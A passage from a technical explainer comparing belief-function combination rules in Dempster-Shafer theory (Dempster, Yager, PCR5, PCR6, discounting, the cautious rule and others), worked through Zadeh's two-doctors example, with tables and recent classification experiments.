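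T and C therefore end with 0.49985 each, and M with 0.0003. The next table compares this result with those of the other rules, and the last column shows each result as betting probabilities.

| Rule | Destination of the conflict | Combined masses | Bel to Pl of M | Pignistic probability of M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | discarded, rest rescaled | M 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 |
| Smets | empty set | M 0.0001, ∅ 0.9999 | 0.0001 to 0.0001 | 1 |
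| Yager | whole frame | M 0.0001, Θ 0.9999 | 0.0001 to 1 | 0.3334 |
| Dubois and Prade | union of the clashing sets | {T, C} 0.9801, {T, M} 0.0099, {M, C} 0.0099, M 0.0001 | 0.0001 to 0.0199 | 0.01 |
| Disjunctive | unions, for all products | the same as Dubois and Prade | 0.0001 to 0.0199 | 0.01 |
| PCR5 | back to the clashing sets | T 0.49985, C 0.49985, M 0.0003 | 0.0003 to 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

All five alternatives give meningitis a mass below 1, but a doctor who followed the betting column would still treat the patient for meningitis under the first two. When the empty set has mass, Smets's pignistic conversion divides by 1 − m(∅). This restores the rescaling he removed from the combination and makes meningitis certain again. Yager's result gives the three diseases nearly equal chances, with meningitis ahead by 0.0001.

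PCR5 has a different weakness. It puts all the mass on single diseases, so the result does not show that the doctors contradicted each other. PCR5 would give almost the same output, 0.5 on each disease, for two doctors who both thought that tumour and concussion were equally likely. Dubois and Prade's rule would give those two doctors 0.25 on each disease and 0.5 on {T, C}, compared with 0.9801 on {T, C} in the table.

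### What the rules do to ordinary evidence

Zadeh's example is extreme, and a rule also has to work when the sources mostly agree, as the two doctors do in Deng and Deng's flu example, where K is 0.31. In the table, B is pneumonia and U is upper respiratory infection.

| Rule | Flu | B | {B, U} | Larger sets and ∅ | Bel to Pl of flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.783 | 0.130 | 0.058 | Θ 0.029 | 0.783 to 0.812 |
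| Smets | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.04 | Θ 0.02, ∅ 0.31 | 0.54 to 0.56 |
| Yager | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.04 | Θ 0.33 | 0.54 to 0.87 |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.04 | {flu, B} 0.21, Θ 0.12 | 0.54 to 0.87 |
| Disjunctive | 0.35 | 0 | 0.06 | {flu, B} 0.21, Θ 0.38 | 0.35 to 0.94 |
| PCR5 | 0.758 | 0.153 | 0.069 | Θ 0.02 | 0.758 to 0.778 |

Both doctors favour flu, yet four of the rules leave it with less belief than the 0.7 it had from Doctor 1 alone. The loss grows with the number of sources. Suppose ten sensors each give 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B. The product of their masses on A is only 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349. Nearly all the rest is conflict, so Yager's rule puts 0.651 on the whole frame when it combines the ten at once. Dempster's rule gives A a belief of almost 1. A Bayesian with even prior odds would reach the same result, which is correct if the sensors are independent and each is right nine times in ten.

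The disjunctive rule loses the most information of these rules. The union of any set with the whole frame is the whole frame, so if a single doctor has no opinion, the combined result keeps nothing of what the others said. The rule is useful when the analyst has a definite reason to think that one of a few sources is wrong, but as a general way to pool evidence it loses information with every report.

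### Smets's open world and an "other" element

*Generalized Evidence Theory* (Yong Deng, 2014) gives an example where Smets's reading of the empty set makes sense. An air force knows that its enemy has three types of fighter, A, B and C, but the enemy has secretly built a fourth. When the new jet flies past, one radar reports A and another reports C. The reports conflict because the true type is not among A, B and C. Smets calls a frame that may omit the true answer an open world.

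Conflict is weak evidence for a missing answer, though, because it also appears when the list of answers is complete. Two sources that both give 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B have a K of 0.48, and the ten sensors that agree on A would put 0.651 on the empty set. That mass can never shrink, since the intersection of the empty set with any later report is still empty. An analyst who read it as the probability of an unknown answer would become more convinced that one exists with each sensor added.

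Wilson considers the open world unnecessary, since an extra element for "none of the others" makes the frame exhaustive again. A small calculation on Zadeh's doctors shows that this element, O for "other", can do everything the empty set does. Let each report leave O open, so that "tumour" becomes {T, O}:

- {T, O} and {C, O} overlap in O, with a product of 0.9801.
- {T, O} with {M, O}, and {M, O} with {C, O}, also overlap in O, with 0.0099 each.
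- {M, O} with {M, O} gives {M, O}, with 0.0001.

O has mass 0.9999 and {M, O} has mass 0.0001. These are Smets's masses, with O in place of the empty set. The translation works for any masses, because the intersection of "A or O" with "B or O" is "(A and B) or O".

Adding O to the frame also exposes an assumption of the open world. There, a doctor who reports a tumour with 0.99 is taken to mean "a tumour or something not on the list", which is no evidence against unlisted diseases. Some doctors may mean that, but one who has seen the tumour on a scan does not. With O in the frame, that doctor can put the 0.99 on T alone, whereas Smets's notation can't distinguish the two reports.

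Smets also tried to justify Dempster's rule by starting in the open world, combining the evidence as if the list might be incomplete, and then conditioning on its being complete. Removing O from the result above turns {M, O} into M with mass 1. Wilson objects that anyone who knows the list is complete should use that knowledge from the start, and calls pretending otherwise "perverse".

### Mass on the empty set as an input

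Deng objects to Smets from the other side. If the world is open, the sources should be able to say so before anybody combines them. Generalized evidence theory therefore lets a source put mass on the empty set, which there stands for whatever lies outside the frame. Its combination rule has three steps:

1. Multiply the two masses on the empty set: m(∅) = m₁(∅) × m₂(∅).
2. Let K be the sum of all products whose intersection is empty, including every product with ∅ in it.
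3. For every other set, divide the conjunctive mass by 1 − K and multiply it by 1 − m(∅).

If K = 1, the rule sets m(∅) to 1.

In Zadeh's example, neither doctor puts mass on the empty set, so the rule reduces to Dempster's rule and still gives meningitis a mass of 1. If each doctor moved the 0.01 they assign to meningitis to their preferred diagnosis, K would rise from 0.9999 to 1, and the result would change from certainty of meningitis to certainty of an unlisted disease.

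The rule also gives too little mass to an outside answer when both sources favour one. In one of Deng's examples, the first source gives 0.2 to a, 0.2 to b and 0.6 to the empty set, which stands for an outside answer. The second gives 0.2 to a, 0.1 to {b, c} and 0.7 to the empty set. Although both sources give the empty set more than half their mass, the rule gives it only 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, with 0.387 on a and 0.193 on b. Deng says that the empty set should behave like any other element. If it did, as Wilson's extra element does, Dempster's rule would divide 0.42 by 0.48, the total mass left after the conflict is removed, and give the outside answer 0.875.

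### Sources with different lists

Sometimes each source's list of possible answers is complete for its own purposes, but the lists differ. *FNBT* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2025) starts with two classifiers that different companies trained on different irises. One classifier's list contains only the species setosa and versicolor, and the other's contains only versicolor and virginica. If the flower is a setosa, the second classifier's report must conflict with a correct report from the first, because setosa is not on the second classifier's list.

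Full negation belief transformation first checks whether one source has a focal set that is disjoint from every focal set of the other. If so, it treats the case as an open world and rewrites the reports. A report supports a set by ruling out the other hypotheses on that source's list, so the method keeps those exclusions and leaves everything else possible. For example, "setosa" from the first classifier becomes "not versicolor", which is {setosa, virginica} on the joint list. Dempster's rule then combines the rewritten reports.

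For Zadeh's doctors, He and colleagues take a zero to mean that the disease was not on the doctor's list, so they add that disease to each of the doctor's diagnoses. Doctor 1's "tumour" becomes {T, C} and "meningitis" becomes {M, C}. Doctor 2's "concussion" becomes {T, C} and "meningitis" becomes {T, M}. The combined masses are 0.9801 for {T, C}, 0.0099 each for T and C, and 0.0001 for M, with no conflict.

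The new method was tested on three standard classification datasets of irises, seeds and wines, each with three classes. One training set contained the first class and half of the second, and the other contained the third class and the rest of the second. The table gives the percentage of test samples that each method classified correctly. The new method assigns each sample to the class with the highest plausibility.

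| Method | Iris | Seeds | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 33.3 | 33.3 | 38.9 |
| Yager | 33.3 | 33.3 | 38.9 |
| Smets | 33.3 | 21.4 | 27.8 |
| Full negation | 93.3 | 83.3 | 86.1 |

The test sets are small, from 30 to 42 samples, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. On the irises, Dempster's rule assigned every flower to the species that both classifiers knew. This is Zadeh's example on real data, with the shared species in place of meningitis. The new method also uses Dempster's rule, so the improvement comes entirely from the rewriting, after which a classifier no longer excludes species it has never seen. The rewriting works like adding O to each report, except that the classes a source leaves open now have names.

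The check that triggers the method is its weak part, because it uses only the masses and so cannot distinguish a disease a doctor ruled out from one the doctor never considered. Zadeh's doctors both knew all three diseases, and if one had given a tumour zero after a clear scan, the method would discard that finding. A tiny change in the masses can also stop the check from triggering the method. If each doctor raises the other's diagnosis from 0 to 0.00001, every focal set in one report has a match in the other, the method leaves the reports unchanged, and Dempster's rule gives meningitis 0.835 instead of 0.0001. Asking each source which answers it considered would avoid the problem, and this information is easy to get for trained classifiers.

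### When the order of the reports matters

Dempster's rule, Smets's rule and the disjunctive rule are associative, so they give the same result however the analyst groups the sources. Yager's rule, Dubois and Prade's rule and PCR5 are not. Smarandache and Dezert, in *An Algorithm for Quasi-Associative and Quasi-Markovian Rules of Combination in Information Fusion*, use three sources that show how much this can matter. The hypotheses A, B and C exclude each other:

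| | A | B | {A, C} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Source 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Source 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The belief in A then depends on the grouping:

| Rule | 1 and 2 first, then 3 | 2 and 3 first, then 1 | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.935 | 0.935 | 0.935 |
| Yager | 0.668 | 0.446 | 0.318 |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.706 | 0.472 | 0.318 |
| PCR5 | 0.768 | 0.723 | 0.693 |

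Under Yager's rule, combining the first two sources leaves a mass of 0.50 on the whole frame. Source 3 then redistributes that mass in proportion to its own masses, most of it to A. If Source 1 comes last instead, most of the mass on the frame goes to B. The last report always has the most influence, because only it is combined with a large ignorance mass created by earlier conflicts. Dubois and Prade's rule has the same bias for the same reason, while PCR5 returns the conflict to definite hypotheses at once and varies less with the order of combination.

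Smarandache and Dezert's remedy is to store the conjunctive result before redistributing any conflict, and to combine each new report with that stored result. The analyst redistributes the conflict only when somebody needs an answer. Yager's and Dubois and Prade's rules then give the figures in the last column, whatever order the reports arrive in. For Yager's rule the analyst needs to keep only the single number K, but Dubois and Prade's rule also requires a record of which sets conflicted.

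The remedy restores order independence but lets ignorance accumulate. In Smarandache and Dezert's example, the belief in A falls from 0.38 after two sources to 0.318 after three and 0.160 after a fourth that gives A and B 0.5 each, although none of the added sources favoured B.

The remedy does not work for PCR5, because PCR5 divides each product according to the masses that the individual sources assigned, and the stored result no longer contains them. Smarandache and Dezert suggest a shortcut that combines all sources but the last with the conjunctive rule and applies PCR5 only to the final step, but they acknowledge that the result depends on the order in which the sources are combined. The exact calculation needs the original masses from every source. If each source has three focal sets, three sources give 27 products to consider and ten give 59,049.

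### PCR5, certainty and the split with PCR6

The main practical argument for PCR5 is that it can revise a conclusion that has become certain. Smarandache and Dezert describe a tracking system that has identified a target as a truck with mass 1. If the next thousand scans all indicate a car, Dempster's rule still gives the truck mass 1. With PCR5, a scan that gives the car 0.9 lowers the truck's mass to 0.574, and another that gives the car 0.6 lowers it to 0.480, so the car has more mass than the truck.

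Dempster's rule can also do this if the mass never reaches 1. Starting from 0.999 for the truck, three scans with 0.9 for the car bring the truck down to 0.578, and a fourth brings it to 0.132. PCR5 lowers a mass of 1 by nearly half after one scan, which is too much if the scan was a misreading and thousands of earlier scans showed a truck. The system's designer would do better to cap the mass at 0.999, or at whatever value reflects the chance of a mistaken identification.

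PCR5 also has trouble with majorities, which led Arnaud Martin and Christophe Osswald to propose PCR6. The two rules are identical for two sources. With three or more, several sources may support the same set within one clashing product. PCR5 multiplies their masses to get that set's share, while PCR6 adds them. In an example from the PCR5 paper, one source gives A 0.2 and two others give B 0.3 and 0.4, with a product of 0.024:

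- PCR5 weighs A at 0.2 and B at 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so A gets 0.015 and B gets 0.009.
- PCR6 weighs A at 0.2 and B at 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, so A gets 0.0053 and B gets 0.0187.

Under PCR5, B loses to A although B has two supporters, each surer than A's only one. The effect is starker when no source has any doubt. If two groups report High and one reports Medium, PCR5 gives each word one half, and would still do so if a hundred groups had reported High. PCR6 gives High two thirds with two such groups and 100/101 with a hundred. PCR6 is clearly preferable for more than two sources, although in the High and Medium examples it simply averages the reports.

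### Spreading the masses before combining them

Aragão and Alcântara (2024), in *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST Benchmark Problem*, change the masses before combining them. They address Tchamova and Dezert's case, in which Doctor 1 assigns mass *a* to disease A and the rest to "A or B", and Doctor 2's definite opinion about a third disease, C, has no effect on the combined result. Their method divides each set's mass equally among its members, as the pignistic transformation does, then multiplies the two sources' weights and rescales. They define the anomaly as a combined result identical to one of the sources, and prove that their method never produces such a result.

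A combined result can differ from Doctor 1's report and still not depend on Doctor 2's. Doctor 1's weights are (1 + a)/2 for A, (1 − a)/2 for B and 0 for C. Doctor 2 gives A and B equal weights, because every mass that contributes to either weight lies on a set containing both. If only single hypotheses carry weights, as the definition states, the combined weights equal Doctor 1's weights, which are Doctor 1's betting probabilities. With a = 0.6, A gets 0.8 and B gets 0.2 whether Doctor 2 gives C 0.05 or 0.95.

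Aragão and Alcântara accept that C remains at zero and say that this does not neglect Doctor 2's opinion, but when one source excludes a hypothesis, the other still cannot raise it above zero. The masses of Zadeh's doctors are already on single diseases, so the method leaves them unchanged and returns Dempster's answer, meningitis with certainty. The method also discards the distinction between ignorance and an even spread of belief before combining the masses.

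### Haenni's objection to changing the rule

In 2002, Haenni questioned whether such rules are real alternatives to Dempster's rule. As Deng summarises the argument, if a model X and a method Y together produce a counterintuitive result, the fault may lie in X, so changing Y is unreasonable. In Zadeh's example, X is the two mass functions, including their zeros, and Y is Dempster's rule.

Dubois and Prade, however, had already argued, as quoted by Pichon and Denœux, that having only one rule is "not very fortunate" for artificial intelligence, which tries to simulate the human mind and so needs some flexibility. Smarandache and Dezert reply more bluntly that every rule is ad hoc to some degree, including Dempster's, because they think its rescaling only serves to make the masses sum to 1. Their argument overlooks Dempster's construction, in which the rescaling is ordinary conditioning.

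The same construction shows that much of the dispute is about labels. Dubois and Prade's rule maps a clashing pair of source states to the union, Yager's maps it to the whole frame, and the disjunctive rule maps every pair to the union. None of these rules deletes any pairs, so each is a different claim about what two reports jointly imply, which in Haenni's terms is a change to X. For Zadeh's patient, it is easier to believe that one of the two contradictory doctors is right, as Dubois and Prade's rule assumes, than that neither can be wrong.

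PCR5 would follow from the construction under a stranger assumption, that whenever two reports clash, exactly one source is right, with a chance proportional to the mass it placed on its own report. A source would then become more trustworthy by stating its view with more confidence, and an overconfident doctor would win most disputes. Smarandache and Dezert defend PCR5 differently, calling it the most mathematically exact redistribution because it traces each product back to the masses that formed it. That describes the calculation accurately, but those masses measure how strongly a source supports a hypothesis. An analyst who must decide between two clashing sources needs to know how often each has been wrong.

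## Correcting the sources before combining them

An analyst can use a record of past errors to weaken each report according to how often its source fails, then apply Dempster's rule unchanged. This follows Haenni's argument that the fault in Zadeh's example lies in the masses. The method requires a reliability figure for every source, and it does not settle what to do when two sources draw on the same evidence.

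### Discounting

Shafer's 1976 book already contains the basic operation, discounting. If a source is unreliable with probability α, the analyst multiplies its masses by 1 − α and moves the rest to the whole frame:

m′(A) = (1 − α) × m(A) for every set A except Θ

m′(Θ) = (1 − α) × m(Θ) + α

The formula assumes that the source is either reliable or unreliable. Mercier, Lefèvre and Delmotte (2010) explain in *Belief Functions Contextual Discounting and Canonical Decompositions* that the analyst adopts the report if the source is reliable, and otherwise discards it and stays ignorant. The formula treats an unreliable source as uninformative, like the drunk witness in the murder case, and does not cover a source that tends to report the opposite of the truth.

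Suppose that each of Zadeh's doctors is reliable with probability 0.9. Doctor 1 then assigns a mass of 0.891 to tumour (T), 0.009 to meningitis (M) and 0.1 to the whole frame (Θ). Doctor 2 assigns the same masses, with concussion (C) in place of tumour. Dempster's rule gives 0.469 each to T and C, 0.010 to M and 0.053 to Θ. A uniform overlap of 0.1 between the diseases gave the same masses in D number theory.

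Dezert and Smarandache questioned Haenni's choice of discount rate, but for this example the rate matters little:

| Reliability of each doctor | T | C | M | Θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.340 | 0.000 |
| 0.999 | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.057 | 0.000 |
| 0.99 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.010 | 0.053 |
| 0.8 | 0.440 | 0.440 | 0.009 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.007 | 0.333 |

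Meningitis leads only if each doctor errs less than about once in 10,000 cases. If they err more often, tumour and concussion tie for the lead, and the error rate mainly determines how much ignorance remains.

A difference in reliability between the doctors matters much more. If Doctor 1 is reliable with probability 0.95 and Doctor 2 with probability 0.8, tumour gets a mass of 0.78 and concussion 0.16. The doctors' odds of being reliable are 19 to 1 and 4 to 1, and the ratio of these odds, 4.75, is also the ratio of the two masses.

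### Reliability that depends on the true answer

A physician may recognise some diseases better than others, and a sensor some targets. Mercier and colleagues had introduced contextual discounting for such cases, and their 2010 paper extends it to overlapping groups of hypotheses. For each chosen group A, the analyst states the probability β that the source is reliable if the truth lies in A. With probability 1 − β, every set that the source reports expands to include A, because a source that cannot recognise the members of A does not rule them out by reporting something else.

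In their traffic example, a source reports on a road with two lanes. It puts 0.8 on "both lanes blocked", 0.1 on the whole frame and 0.1 on the empty set. It is reliable with probability 0.8 in heavy traffic (no lane or one lane free) and 0.6 in light traffic (one or two lanes free). The 0.8 on "both blocked" then splits into three parts:

- 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.384 stays on "both blocked".
- 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.096 moves to "no lane or one lane free".
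- The remaining 0.32 moves to the whole frame, because the source often fails in light traffic and may have missed a free road.

Contextual discounting also preserves more of what Zadeh's doctors know. Suppose Doctor 1 is fully reliable on tumours and meningitis but only 0.9 reliable on concussions, while Doctor 2 is 0.9 reliable on tumours and fully reliable on the other two diseases. Dempster's rule then gives tumour and concussion 0.474 each, "tumour or concussion" 0.052 and meningitis 0.0005. Ordinary discounting gave meningitis 0.010 because it also weakened the doctors' evidence against meningitis.

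Each β should measure how reliable a source is when the object is truly of a given type, not how often a given report is correct. Mercier and colleagues describe a sensor that reports "a" for all ten objects of type a, but for ten objects of type b reports "a" five times and "b" five times. They call it reliable for a and unreliable for b. A report of "a" therefore becomes "a or b", while a report of "b" stays as it is, because the sensor would have recognised an a. Counting how often each report was correct gives the opposite impression, 10 out of 15 for "a" and 5 out of 5 for "b". An analyst who used these fractions in the formula as the reliabilities for a and b would correct the wrong report.

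Such counts are easy to make for trained classifiers, because their past outputs can be compared with known answers. *Negation-Aware Weighted Information Fusion for Reliable Evidential Reasoning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses labelled training data in a simpler way. It turns each source's masses into probabilities, takes half the squared distance between these and the correct answer, averages it over the training set, and subtracts the average from 1. The resulting score is not the probability that the source is reliable. With two classes, a source that always gives each one 0.5 scores 0.75, although its output gives no information about which class is correct.

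### Measuring disagreement without a record

When nobody has a record of a source's errors, many authors estimate its reliability from how far it disagrees with the others. The conflict K is a poor measure of this disagreement because it can be high even when two sources give identical reports. If both give five hypotheses a mass of 0.2 each, the products on matching hypotheses sum to only 5 × 0.04 = 0.2, so K is 0.8. K is the probability that two independent draws contradict each other, and draws from a spread-out distribution usually do.

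Cattaneo's *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* offers a better measure of conflict. It keeps each source's masses but allows any pairing of them, as in Zadeh and Ralescu's tables of patients. The measure is the smallest conflict that any pairing can produce, which equals the largest value of Bel₁(A) − Pl₂(A) over all propositions A. It is above zero only if one source's belief in some proposition exceeds the other's plausibility for it.

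Most weighting schemes use a distance instead. The Jousselme distance treats two mass functions as vectors with one entry for each set:

d = √(½ × sum over all A and B of (m₁(A) − m₂(A)) × (m₁(B) − m₂(B)) × |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|)

The last factor makes masses on similar sets count as close. *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines disagreement and vagueness in one number, called chaos-conflict. The next table applies all four measures to the same pairs of reports.

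| Two reports | K | Minimum conflict | Jousselme distance | Chaos-conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, 0.2 on each of five hypotheses | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Deng and Deng's flu doctors | 0.31 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Certain of a tumour; no opinion | 0 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Zadeh's doctors | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The third row shows a weakness of the distance. A doctor with no opinion contradicts nobody, but is almost as far from a confident colleague by this measure as Zadeh's doctors are from each other. Weights based on the distance will therefore penalise a source for being ignorant as if it were wrong.

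Chaos-conflict has the same weakness and shares K's fault in the first row. Li and colleagues defend the high value for identical vague reports by arguing that such reports do not help anyone decide. That may be a reason to give the reports little weight, but it does not make them contradictory. Li and colleagues also list insensitivity to refinement among the measure's properties, but their proof covers only added hypotheses that carry no mass. When two sources are both certain of a tumour, chaos-conflict is 0, but dividing "tumour" into two varieties raises the value for the same reports to 0.69.

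### Averaging and weighting

In 2000, C. K. Murphy proposed averaging the masses from all n sources and then using Dempster's rule to combine the average with itself n − 1 times. The average of Zadeh's two reports is 0.495 on T, 0.495 on C and 0.01 on M. Combining it with itself once gives 0.4999 each on T and C, and 0.0002 on M.

Averaging removes the zeros, so neither doctor can rule out the other's diagnosis. But it replaces their opinions with two identical ones, split between a tumour and a concussion, that neither doctor holds. It also lets a source with no information change the result. If one doctor puts 0.6 on flu and another has no opinion, the average puts 0.3 on flu, and combining that average with itself by Dempster's rule gives 0.51. Combining the two original opinions directly by the same rule leaves the belief at 0.6.

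In 2004 Yong Deng, who later introduced D numbers, and his colleagues replaced the plain average with a weighted one. Each source's support is the sum of its similarities to the others, where similarity is 1 minus the Jousselme distance, and its weight is its share of the total support. Two sources always get equal weights, because the distance between them is the same in both directions. The scheme therefore gives Murphy's result for Zadeh's doctors, and no measure of their disagreement can show which of them is wrong.

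A third doctor changes this. Suppose that Doctor 3 gives the same report as Doctor 1:

| Method | T | C | M | Θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Discounting all three at reliability 0.9 | 0.905 | 0.083 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Murphy's average | 0.889 | 0.111 | 0.000 | 0 |
| Distance-based weights | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0 |

Dempster's rule still returns meningitis, because Doctor 2's zero for a tumour rules it out however many other doctors support it. The distance-based scheme instead almost ignores Doctor 2, giving him a weight of only 0.01. The average then has just 0.0097 on concussion, and combining it with itself reduces that to about one in a million. Two doctors disagreeing with one is modest evidence that the one is mistaken, and discounting treats it that way. If Doctors 1 and 3 read the same scan, their agreement isn't even modest evidence against Doctor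 2, because it shows only that they saw the same picture.

### Sources that share evidence

Discounting does not correct for shared evidence either. Suppose two doctors' reports each put 0.6 on flu and 0.4 on the whole frame. Dempster's rule raises the belief in flu to 0.84, which is right if the reports are based on separate findings. If the second doctor only repeats the first, the belief should stay at 0.6.

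Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, designed the cautious rule for sources whose overlap nobody can describe exactly. It works on weights. A report that puts 1 − w on a single set and w on the whole frame has weight w for that set, so a small weight means strong evidence. Every mass function with some mass on the whole frame breaks down into such pieces in exactly one way. If its other focal sets do not overlap, the weight of each is

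w(A) = m(Θ) / (m(A) + m(Θ))

For a belief of 0.6 in flu, this gives a weight of 0.4 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.4. Dempster's rule multiplies the two sources' weights for each set, while the cautious rule takes the smaller one. Combining two reports of weight 0.4 with the cautious rule therefore gives 0.4, and the belief in flu stays at 0.6 however many times the report is repeated. The order of combination makes no difference.

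Denœux derives the minimum from a principle of least commitment. The analyst trusts both sources, so the combined weights must be at least as strong as each source's own. Among the results that meet this condition, the analyst picks the least informative.

The cautious rule also handles partly shared evidence, but it can ignore some of the independent evidence. Suppose two doctors read the same scan, which supports flu at 0.5, and each does a separate examination that supports flu at 0.2. Each doctor's weight is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which again gives a belief of 0.6. Counting the scan once and both examinations gives a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 and a belief of 0.68. Dempster's rule gives 0.84, which is too high, and the cautious rule gives 0.6, which is too low because it also treats the two examinations as one.

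That loss is not always small. In Deng and Deng's flu example, Doctor 1's weights are 0.125 for flu and 0.333 for "pneumonia or upper respiratory infection". Doctor 2's are 0.286 for flu and 0.4 for pneumonia. The cautious rule keeps 0.125 for flu and both weights against it:

| | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Dempster's rule | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in flu | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.783 | 0.483 |
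| Belief in pneumonia | 0 | 0.3 | 0.130 | 0.310 |

Both doctors favour flu, yet the combined belief in it is lower than either doctor's own. The rule merges their support for flu because both assign it to the same set, but it counts their evidence for other diseases in full because they assign it to different sets. An analyst who suspects that the doctors share evidence would hardly expect only the evidence for flu to count for less.

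Cattaneo's minimum-conflict combination avoids this. It pairs the masses so that as little as possible falls on disjoint sets, and breaks ties by choosing the least specific result. For the flu doctors it gives flu 0.7 and pneumonia 0.3, as in Zadeh and Ralescu's conflict-free table. Whenever the minimum conflict is zero, no belief falls below the value either source gave it. Denœux objects that the result depends on the order in which three or more sources are combined. Cattaneo showed that no rule in his family can both leave repeated reports unchanged and be independent of order.

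Neither Cattaneo's combination nor the cautious rule resolves Zadeh's example on its own. Cattaneo's combination pairs the two 0.01 masses on meningitis and has to pair tumour with concussion, so rescaling makes meningitis certain again. The cautious rule is undefined because the doctors leave no mass on the whole frame. If both doctors are first discounted at reliability 0.9, the cautious rule gives tumour and concussion 0.471 each, meningitis 0.005 and the whole frame 0.053. Dempster's rule gives nearly the same result on the discounted masses, because meningitis is the only hypothesis that both doctors mention.

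### A minimum rule that needs no ignorance

Denœux does not consider the need for mass on the whole frame a serious limit, because nearly all evidence is imperfect and no real coin is exactly balanced. But many classifiers output probability distributions that put no mass on the whole frame. *Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for dependent sources that accepts any mass function.

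They first convert a report to degrees between 0 and 1, in layers. The first layer gives each hypothesis x a degree of possibility based on its pignistic probability p:

Poss(x) = sum of min(p(x), p(y)) over all hypotheses y

Further layers describe how the report distributes mass over pairs, triples and larger sets. Within each layer, the analyst combines two reports by taking the minimum, the product or a similar function of each pair of matching entries. If the highest degree in the combined first layer is below 1, the shortfall goes to the empty set. Zhou and colleagues prove that the result always converts back to a valid mass function. If the analyst uses the minimum, combining a report with itself leaves it unchanged.

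In one of their examples, the first source assigns three hypotheses masses of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, and the second assigns them 0.10, 0.65 and 0.25. Dempster's rule returns 0.191, 0.678 and 0.130. The corresponding degrees of possibility are 1, 0.75 and 0.45 for the first source and 0.3, 1 and 0.6 for the second. The smaller of the two degrees for each hypothesis is 0.3, 0.75 and 0.45, and these convert to masses of 0.10, 0.475 and 0.175, with 0.25 on the empty set. The second hypothesis still has the largest mass, but its lead is smaller than under Dempster's rule.

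For Zadeh's two doctors, the minimum leaves only meningitis, as Bychkova and colleagues' rule did. Meningitis keeps a degree of 0.02 and the empty set gets 0.98, so rescaling would again make meningitis certain. A rule for dependent sources addresses double counting, which was never the problem in this example.

Zhou and colleagues criticise the cautious rule because it puts 0.98 on the empty set in one example. One of the two sources in that example puts most of its mass on pairs of hypotheses and only 0.01 on the whole frame. Its decomposition contains nearly certain evidence for each of the three pairs, offset by weights of about 10, 7 and 12 on the single hypotheses. Smets interpreted weights above 1 as a debt of belief, which new evidence must cancel before anyone starts to believe the hypothesis. The other source's weights on the single hypotheses are all near 1, so taking the minimum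 weights removes the offsets. This leaves strong evidence for all three pairs, although no hypothesis belongs to all three. Denœux acknowledges that his rule can be more committed than the conjunctive rule for mass functions like this one.

They also tested the rules on images of digits and on wine and breast cancer data. They divided the features into three overlapping views, trained a simple classifier on each, and combined the outputs:

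| Rule | Average accuracy over five tests |
|---|---|
| Two tunable rules | 0.918 and 0.919 |
| Minimum | 0.916 |
| Product | 0.909 |
| Conjunctive rule | 0.907 |
| Majority vote | 0.893 |
| Cautious rule | 0.814 |

The views share features by design, so the conjunctive rule counts some evidence twice, but it scores only about one percentage point below the best rule. The cautious rule probably scores poorly because of how it treats probability distributions. It is undefined for them, but if the analyst first discounts both distributions by the same amount and lets that amount approach zero, the rule takes the larger of the two probabilities for each class and rescales. One overconfident classifier can then keep a wrong class among the leading candidates, whatever the others output.

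Current applications often ignore the problem. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, predict signs of stress, depression and suicidal thoughts from Reddit posts. They derive four views from each post, one from the language model BERT and three from a single Llama model prompted separately about symptoms, emotions and patterns of thought. They assume the views are independent and combine them with Dempster's rule. If each view put 0.6 on "stress" and the rest on the whole frame, the combined belief in "stress" would be 0.974. On the stress data, removing any one view lowers the system's score for ranking posts only from 0.928 to between 0.925 and 0.927, which suggests the views largely repeat one another.

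Ruan and colleagues report that their system's uncertainty separates its errors from its correct answers better than rival methods do on two of three datasets. This is useful, but it could hold even if the system double counts evidence, because doubtful predictions still rank below the rest if the rule makes every prediction too confident by a similar amount. Training on the combined output may also compensate for some of the overlap.

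### The 2025 and 2026 experiments

Hu and colleagues' method corrects the masses before it discounts them. It treats each feature in a dataset as a source and rates how compatible its value is with each class, giving the best class a 1. A lower rating counts as evidence against that class without favouring any particular rival. If three classes rate 1, 0.6 and 0.1, the mass is 0.36 on the first class, 0.54 on "first or second", 0.04 on "first or third" and 0.06 on the whole frame. The method then discounts each source by the score from the training data and by the share of its mass that is not ignorance.

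They compared it with twelve classifiers on eight public datasets, including irises, wines and several medical ones, with 100 rounds of five-fold cross-validation. The method reached an average accuracy of 87.34%, against 87.03% for the best rival, a support vector machine. With random noise added to the data it reached 73.68%, against 72.64%. Their test of the components shows where the gain comes from:

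| Version | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Full method | 87.34 |
| Without any discounting | 87.02 |
| Without evidence against classes | 83.09 |

Discounting adds a third of a percentage point, while the better masses add more than four. This supports keeping Dempster's rule and changing its inputs, but most of the gain comes from improving the masses each source reports rather than from adjusting how far the analyst trusts the source.

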